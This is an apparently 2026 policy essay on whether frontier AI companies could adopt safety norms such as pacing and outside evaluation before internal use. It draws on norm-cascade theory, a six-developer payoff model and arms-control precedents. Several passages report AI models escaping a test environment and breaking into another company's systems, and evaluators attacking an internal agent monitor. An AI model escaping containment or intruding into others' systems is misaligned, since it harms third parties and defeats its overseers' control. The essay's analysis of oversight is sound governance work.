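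The ban on blinding lasers suggests a solution to part of this problem, because it covers lasers designed to blind and not others that happen to do so. Several AI companies openly state that they intend to build superintelligence, so a rule against trying to build it would at least have had an obvious target in 2025. But a company could evade the rule by changing its mission statement. The word "superintelligence" has also become less useful. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and asked Congress to write the new term into law, and under that usage a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters.

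"Pacing" is the vaguest of the four terms. Amodei promises that progress "will still seem fast", so nobody outside a company could tell paced progress from ordinary progress. METR estimated that in October, the month after his essay, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is too soon to call the promise broken, and the essay gave no rate to judge it by. On 8 December Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models improve but disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down. The promise about evaluators is much easier to check, because they are supposed to have offices, badges and company laptops. By November Anthropic had started working with some evaluators.

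### Whether the signatures mattered

The organisers think that public support has to come first. In its press release for the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute objected that companies were pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent". According to its preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush. This resembles Sunstein's account of why norms collapse. A senator who privately wants a ban may keep quiet until she knows that voters and colleagues want one too, and she can infer from a list that includes both Bannon and Rice that it is safe to say so.

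Critics reply that signatures from people who don't train models change nothing, because developers act according to competitive pressure. Martin wrote in a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even after the chief executives had endorsed one.

As of the summer of 2026, the evidence supports the critics. No one has identified a training run that the 2023 letter stopped. The superintelligence statement drew more than 70,000 signatures, but no leading company gave up superintelligence as a goal in response.

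The events of September are harder to interpret. Public alarm does seem to have moved the companies, as the organisers had predicted. But people were alarmed by accidents and annoyed by data centres, and nobody can say how much the open letters added. Amodei gives them no credit. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. In September he wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act on their own or deceive anyone, so developers would have learned little from the extra time.

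Amodei has a point about the research, but the letter's signatories also wanted laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outsiders would audit, and that work did not depend on how capable the models were. In July 2026, Amodei himself signed a statement that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI down deliberately. Starting on those tools earlier would have been worthwhile, even if six months was too short to finish them.

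The companies' eventual answer, pacing, also creates a new difficulty for the organisers because it is a rival norm, much weaker than a pause or a prohibition. Executives adopted it when legislators were considering something stronger. If it satisfies the public, the campaigns will have helped to produce the standard that displaces their own. Sacks's dare is a reasonable test of whether pacing is more than a substitute for stronger rules, although he presumably expected the companies to fail. Anthropic has passed the part of the test that concerns evaluators, but no company has yet named a figure for speed that anyone could hold it to.

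## What a cascade among a few AI companies would require

Only the landmine ban comes close to passing all four tests for a cascade. Several other norms changed their adopters' behavior but did not cascade. Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons reached two-thirds of states, but it has had no known effect on any weapon.

| Norm | Critical mass, including critical adopters | Acceleration | Influence of peers | Changed conduct |
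|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Yes, but without the United States, Russia or China | Yes | Probably | Yes for members, partly for others |
| Blinding laser ban | Yes | No | Little sign | Yes in the United States, unclear elsewhere |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No |
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Two-thirds of states, few critical adopters | Probably, until 2025 | In some regions | None known |
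| AI companies' limits on weapons work | No | No | Mostly against the norm | Google in 2018, Anthropic in 2026 |
| Peer inspection of nuclear plants | Yes, every utility | No, they joined together | Strong once they had joined | Probably |
| Responsible Care | Yes, most large chemical makers | No | Weak | Not on pollution, perhaps on accidents |
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes in the United States, no in China | Yes, before an official deadline | Some, early on | Some extra safeguards |
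| Stopping if a model is unsafe | Twenty signatories, some of which have since weakened it | No | Against the norm | None known |
| Halting frontier development | No | No | No | None known |

Where conduct changed, others could usually see whether an actor had kept the rule, and keeping it required less sacrifice than one might expect. Few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, many members of the landmine treaty had little use for mines, and utilities saved money by running their reactors better. Lamberth and Scharre find a similar pattern in the history of weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Limits tend to hold when the weapon is not especially valuable, the rule is simple, each side can check on the others, and few countries have to agree. Google's and Anthropic's refusals of military work are exceptions because the companies gave up more, and none of their main competitors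 followed.

A safety norm for frontier AI would have the advantage of needing few parties. But it would require companies to delay or expose the work they value most, and judging by these cases, that is a serious handicap.

### States and companies as adopters

Governments with few mines gave up little by joining the landmine treaty, and their numbers put pressure on the producers. Frontier AI has no such group of early adopters, because every frontier developer is a producer. Smaller companies can sign a pledge, but a frontier developer has little reason to follow firms that, like most signatories of the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, give up nothing by signing.

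Companies also have more to fear from one another than states do, because a developer that falls behind can quickly lose customers, staff and investors. A government that renounces a weapon seldom loses citizens to a neighbour that keeps it. Companies can also abandon a commitment faster, since they can rewrite a safety policy in a day, while a state must give six months' notice before it leaves the landmine treaty.

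Other differences make a norm easier to establish among companies than among states. Legislators can force American companies to obey a law, whereas nobody can force the United States to join a treaty. A developer can give outside evaluators desks and passes under an ordinary contract, while an army is unlikely to offer a campaign group the same access. Researchers also move between developers and take their ideas of good practice with them.

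Two of the four tests are much less informative with so few developers. A third of six developers is only two, and six adoption dates can hardly show whether adoption accelerated. The evidence has to come mainly from the other two tests, which are whether later adopters acted because earlier ones had and whether any of them did something they would rather have avoided.

### Six developers and one norm

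Suppose six developers each decide whether to adopt a safety norm. An adopter gets 2, from safer models and a better reputation, but loses 1 for each of its five rivals that has not adopted, because those rivals take business from it. A non-adopter gets 0. If k rivals have adopted:

adopter's payoff = 2 − (5 − k) = k − 3

| Rivals that have adopted | Adopter | Non-adopter, no penalty | Non-adopter, penalty of 3 | Non-adopter, penalty of 4 |
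|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −4 |

Without a penalty, a developer gains by adopting only once four of its five rivals have adopted. In Granovetter's terms, every developer has a threshold of four, so nobody starts. A developer that adopts alone gets −3, compared with 0 when nobody adopts. If all six adopted, each would get 2 and none would want to leave.

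A legal penalty of 3 on non-adopters lowers the threshold to one rival, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to zero. So a law too weak to make any developer adopt by itself can still bring them all in if one volunteers. The law might even be temporary, because once all six have adopted, each still gets 2 from adopting and 0 from not adopting after the penalty ends. But the penalty has to be large compared with what a developer would lose to its rivals, and California's is not.

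Even if all five rivals have signed, a developer may stay out because it doubts they will comply. Suppose each rival complies with probability q. On average 5q of them comply, so an adopter expects a net gain of 5q − 3, which is positive only if q exceeds 0.6. A developer that thinks its rivals keep their word half the time expects a loss of 0.5 and doesn't sign.

Inspection can give developers reason for more trust. It also makes penalties effective, since a penalty of 6 that reaches only half of violators deters about as well as a penalty of 3 that reaches all of them. Law can also partly make up for a lack of trust. If every violator faces a penalty of 2, q needs to exceed only 0.2.

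By the same arithmetic, the norm could collapse. If one of six adopters leaves, the other five still get 1 each and stay. If two leave, the remaining four get 0 and no longer gain by staying. If three leave, the other three get −1 each and leave too, unless a penalty of 3 makes leaving worse. Suspicion alone can also make the norm collapse if it pushes q below 0.6. The clauses about rivals in some safety frameworks make this more likely, because they let a company act on its suspicion.

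### Where the model is too simple

Developers differ in how much they gain from adopting, and these differences can start a cascade that would not start among identical companies. Suppose the gain is 5.5 for one developer, 4.5 for the next, and then 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The one with the most to gain adopts alone, which makes adopting worthwhile for the second, and so on until all six have adopted. If all six had the average gain of 3 instead, each would wait for three others and none would adopt. This is why a company that cares unusually about safety, or recruits unusually well because of it, can matter a lot.

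A more worrying simplification is that a non-adopter gets 0 whatever its rivals do. It might instead gain from their restraint, say 1 for every rival that adopts, because slower rivals leave it more of the market. With k adopting rivals, a non-adopter then gets k while an adopter still gets k − 3, so a company always does better by not adopting. This version has no tipping point, and only a penalty of more than 3 for not adopting would change any company's choice.

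Which version is more accurate probably depends on the norm. If five developers stopped training for a year, the sixth could gain an enormous lead, so a halt resembles the second version. The sixth would gain little if the other five each waited two weeks for an outside report. This is a strong reason to look for a first norm that delays developers by only days or weeks.

The model also counts all rivals equally, although a developer worries much more about its closest competitor than about one that is a year behind. It also leaves out everyone except the developers. The public might benefit greatly from a norm that no developer ever gains by following, and in that case the companies' incentives are a reason to legislate.

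### Whether six companies can cascade at all

A sceptic might say that six companies can negotiate an agreement, but that a norm cannot cascade among them. This argument assumes that a cascade requires many actors, that each of the six developers knows its own choice will influence the others, and that companies in that position will negotiate and then adopt the norm together or not at all.

Threshold models work with any number of actors, so a cascade does not require a crowd. The six developers with unequal gains cascade in theory. But a small group has no spare members to fill a gap between thresholds. If the developer with a gain of 4.5 had a gain of 3.5 instead, no other developer would follow the first adopter.

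AI companies know that their choices affect their rivals, but this doesn't rule out a cascade. Canada and its partners also knew that their choices would affect other governments when they engineered support for the landmine ban. A company can adopt a norm partly to draw its rivals in, and it is still peer influence if the rivals follow because staying out has become embarrassing.

Some evidence supports the premise about negotiation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis had proposed the body in July, modelling it on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The White House accord, which six companies signed on the same day, also looks more like a bargain than a cascade.

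By 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, cited supportive statements from five chief executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to admitting outside evaluators, but Anthropic had moved first and OpenAI had matched it without waiting for a joint agreement.

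For American companies, a bargain may even be legally harder than a cascade, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals but leaves each company free to be careful on its own. Only a weaker version of the sceptic's conclusion therefore follows, which is that a cascade among six companies would be short, easily broken, and difficult to tell apart from a bargain.

### Pressure from larger groups

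Six companies may be too few for a reliable cascade, but there are many states, investors, insurers, customers and staff. A norm that spread among these groups could change what each developer gains or loses. In the model, if recruits and customers raised an adopter's gain from 2 to 4, adopting would be worthwhile once two rivals had adopted, instead of four.

Legislators have gone furthest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Three American states, Illinois, California and New York, have laws on frontier AI, far fewer than a third of the fifty. But the share matters less than usual because a developer can't easily avoid doing business in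 California or New York.

Staff have the clearest record of influencing developers, and Amodei's story about recruits describes one way they do it. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But neither staff nor customers stopped OpenAI's or Google's agreements with the Pentagon.

Investors have begun to press technology companies on ethics. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025), a coalition that includes the asset managers Amundi and Fidelity International decided in 2024 that publishing AI principles was no longer enough, and started asking how companies implement them. The coalition focuses on ethics and human rights rather than catastrophic accidents. An investor with shares in several developers has a reason to want all of them to be careful, since one disaster could damage all its holdings, but it also wants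 them to grow.

There is even less evidence on insurers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommended outside assurance for some uses of AI in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The company has a commercial interest in the matter. Its proposal concerns how financial institutions use AI, so it would affect developers only indirectly.

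Insurers and customers also have a narrower interest than the public does. A bank wants to know whether the model it buys is safe to use, but it has much less reason to ask what a developer is doing with a stronger model that is not yet for sale. Legislators and developers' own staff are more promising sources of pressure over unreleased models.

### Outside evaluation before internal use

One candidate for a first norm is that a frontier developer should not let its staff or AI agents use a more capable model for research and operations until independent evaluators have examined the model and its safeguards and reported their findings. Developers would still have to run the model to test it.

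Models can do harm well before anyone sells them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the timing of the incident supports its point. The body the companies were discussing would test models only before public deployment, which would also be too late to catch such a problem.

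Timing is also fairly easy to check. An evaluator can record when it delivered its report and when the company first put the model into general use. "More capable" is harder to define, and developers produce new versions of a model continually, so it is unclear when "before" ends. The rule could use a particular event as the deadline, such as the first time a new model gets access to the company's own code and computing clusters.

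The first adopters critical to the norm's purpose are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the leading developers and use their models in their own research. Meta and SpaceXAI come next. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but it matters mainly as a chipmaker. The leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also critical if the norm is to work worldwide.

| Stage | Who has to act | Observable sign | Position in December 2026 |
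|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Evaluators and one leading developer | The developer publishes the rule and keeps a model out of general use until a report arrives | Pilots and promises of access, but no known case of waiting |
| Tipping | The other critical adopters | They adopt the same rule and cite the first company, with no official deadline near | Not reached |
| Internalisation | Engineers, managers and boards | Reports come before general use year after year, even when a rival is ahead | Not reached |

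The norm is somewhere in the first stage. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to consider results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate". The first trial of evaluators inside a company was in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues.

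Later promises were broader, but their value depends on how companies carry them out. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

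A team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This is a valuable protection, but Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Goodfire's role is less like an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

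In the model's terms, agreements like these raise q, but less than full access would. None of them requires OpenAI to wait for a report before using an AI model. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. That would probably be better than a single check before use, because safeguards can fail later. But without a duty to wait, there would be no obvious moment at which a developer has to give something up, so it seems best to combine continuous assessment with that duty.

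Tipping will be hard to recognise in the next few months because the White House has set deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories of the accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Six hirings in December would therefore be weak evidence of peer influence, as was the rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no fixed date to finish.

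Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, they would need to see one another's results, as nuclear chief executives do, but under the accord each company's auditors' reports go to a committee of its own board (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A better sign of tipping would be if Google DeepMind or OpenAI delayed internal use of a model in 2027 and gave as its reason that its main rival had already done so.

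Internalisation is a long way off, even among specialists. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim. This was a pilot coded by one person, and the sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such a test could be as high as about a quarter. If people who study AI safety seldom have outsiders check their results, few engineers can have learned to regard such checks as routine. Navaie also describes a coordination problem, in which whoever adopts stricter standards first is at a disadvantage, and looks to institutions to offset that disadvantage.

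### Competition law

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Much of their evidence is public statements. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

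The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as protecting incumbents, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry are just as suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's debate *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that no exemption is needed because existing law can already recognise genuine and narrow safety cooperation.

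Outside evaluation carries much less antitrust risk than pacing because each company can adopt it separately and it sets no common price, output or speed. Evaluators who work at several companies could still pass on commercial secrets, though companies can limit this risk through vetting and waiting periods between assignments. Companies that jointly punished a holdout might also be accused of a boycott. Antitrust law already made it harder for chemical makers to punish members that broke their rules, so it would be better for governments to impose the penalties in the model.

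### New entrants, open models and China

A norm among six developers does not bind a seventh. In the model, one entrant that never adopts raises the number of adopting rivals needed from four to five, so all six original developers have to take part. With a second such entrant, each of the six gains 0 even if they all adopt. In reality, an entrant far behind the frontier would matter much less than a leading rival, and training the best models is very expensive. But the low uptake of peer inspection among new reactor companies suggests that newcomers may not join on their own.

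Anyone can download and run an open-weight model once it is released, so the norm would cover such a model only while its developer alone has it. Evaluators can examine the model before the developer uses or releases it, but after release nobody can make every user wait for a report, and a user can remove the safeguards. The norm therefore can't substitute for rules about release.

Chinese developers are the hardest case. They would be very unlikely to admit an American organisation to their computing clusters, and American companies would likewise object to Chinese evaluators. Lamberth and Scharre describe this as a general obstacle to arms control, since the transparency that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses. Chinese evaluators could assess the developers in China, but American developers might not trust their reports, which would mean a low q in the model.

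American companies can still start without Chinese developers. If a report delays a model by two weeks, the company gives up little of its lead over them and may avoid an accident that would set it back further. This argument weakens as evaluations take longer or start to block models, so the norm could lose American support just as it began to make a difference to safety.

### Governments that punish restraint

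The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed developers that a government can penalize restraint heavily. In the model, moving a penalty of 3 from non-adopters to adopters changes an adopter's payoff to k − 6. That payoff is negative even if all five rivals have adopted, so no amount of peer influence would make adopting worthwhile.

The American government has so far been much more receptive to outside evaluation than to limits on military use. The accord calls for outside evaluation and says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Quick evaluation also takes nothing away from officials who want to use a model, but delays would create conflict. If the Pentagon wanted a new model immediately and its maker insisted on waiting for an evaluation report, the appeals court's September ruling suggests that the Pentagon could treat that condition as a reason to exclude the company.

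A developer can reduce this risk by adopting the rule for internal use and keeping it out of government contracts. That leaves a large exception, but the candidate norm mainly concerns what happens inside the company. A law would protect developers better, since a company legally required to wait is not defying anyone by waiting.

### A conditional treaty

Governments could also agree on such rules without waiting for companies to adopt them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine each model and its developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the auditors and could order a pause only if it found the risks unacceptable.

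*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. It aims to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence under present conditions, because its drafters expect that doing so would kill everyone. If they are right, audits of individual models would be far too weak. But governments that doubt this are more likely to accept a treaty that lets development continue when auditors find it safe.

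Scholefield and colleagues show that even supporters disagree widely about where oversight should begin. The strictest proposed threshold is 10^21 arithmetic operations, and the loosest is 10^25, ten thousand times higher. Any threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

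The institutes would also have to decide, on uncertain evidence, what counts as unacceptable. Researchers cannot yet certify that a model is safe, and a model that answers biology questions well might still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. One camp, which Scholefield and colleagues associate with Miotti and Wasil, would therefore make developers prove that a model is safe. Another, represented by Righetti, wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping it. With today's methods, the first rule might stop almost every frontier model and the second very few.

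A treaty could provide the main things that the six-developer model of a cascade lacks when it has no law behind it. It could impose real penalties, bind new entrants in every member state, and let competitors slow down together because governments had ordered it. It would also move the decision to stop away from the company that would lose by stopping.

The obvious difficulty is getting the United States and China to join. Neither joined the landmine treaty, and one government's objection has been enough to block negotiations on autonomous weapons. A treaty on frontier AI would at least depend on fewer countries. Lamberth and Scharre note that arms control was easier in the Cold War partly because only two powers had to agree, and that states generally keep to limits because they fear retaliation by rivals, whether or not the limits are legally binding. An informal understanding between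 the United States and China might therefore do more than a treaty signed by a hundred countries that have no frontier developers.

A company norm on outside evaluation could make such an agreement easier to reach, because evaluators would already have experience when governments negotiated, and diplomats could borrow the companies' definitions. But governments might accept voluntary evaluation as a reason to put off a treaty, as some have done with voluntary declarations on military AI. Campaigners can reduce that risk by asking from the start for a power to stop a model, and by treating reports that nobody has to act on as a weaker, rival norm.
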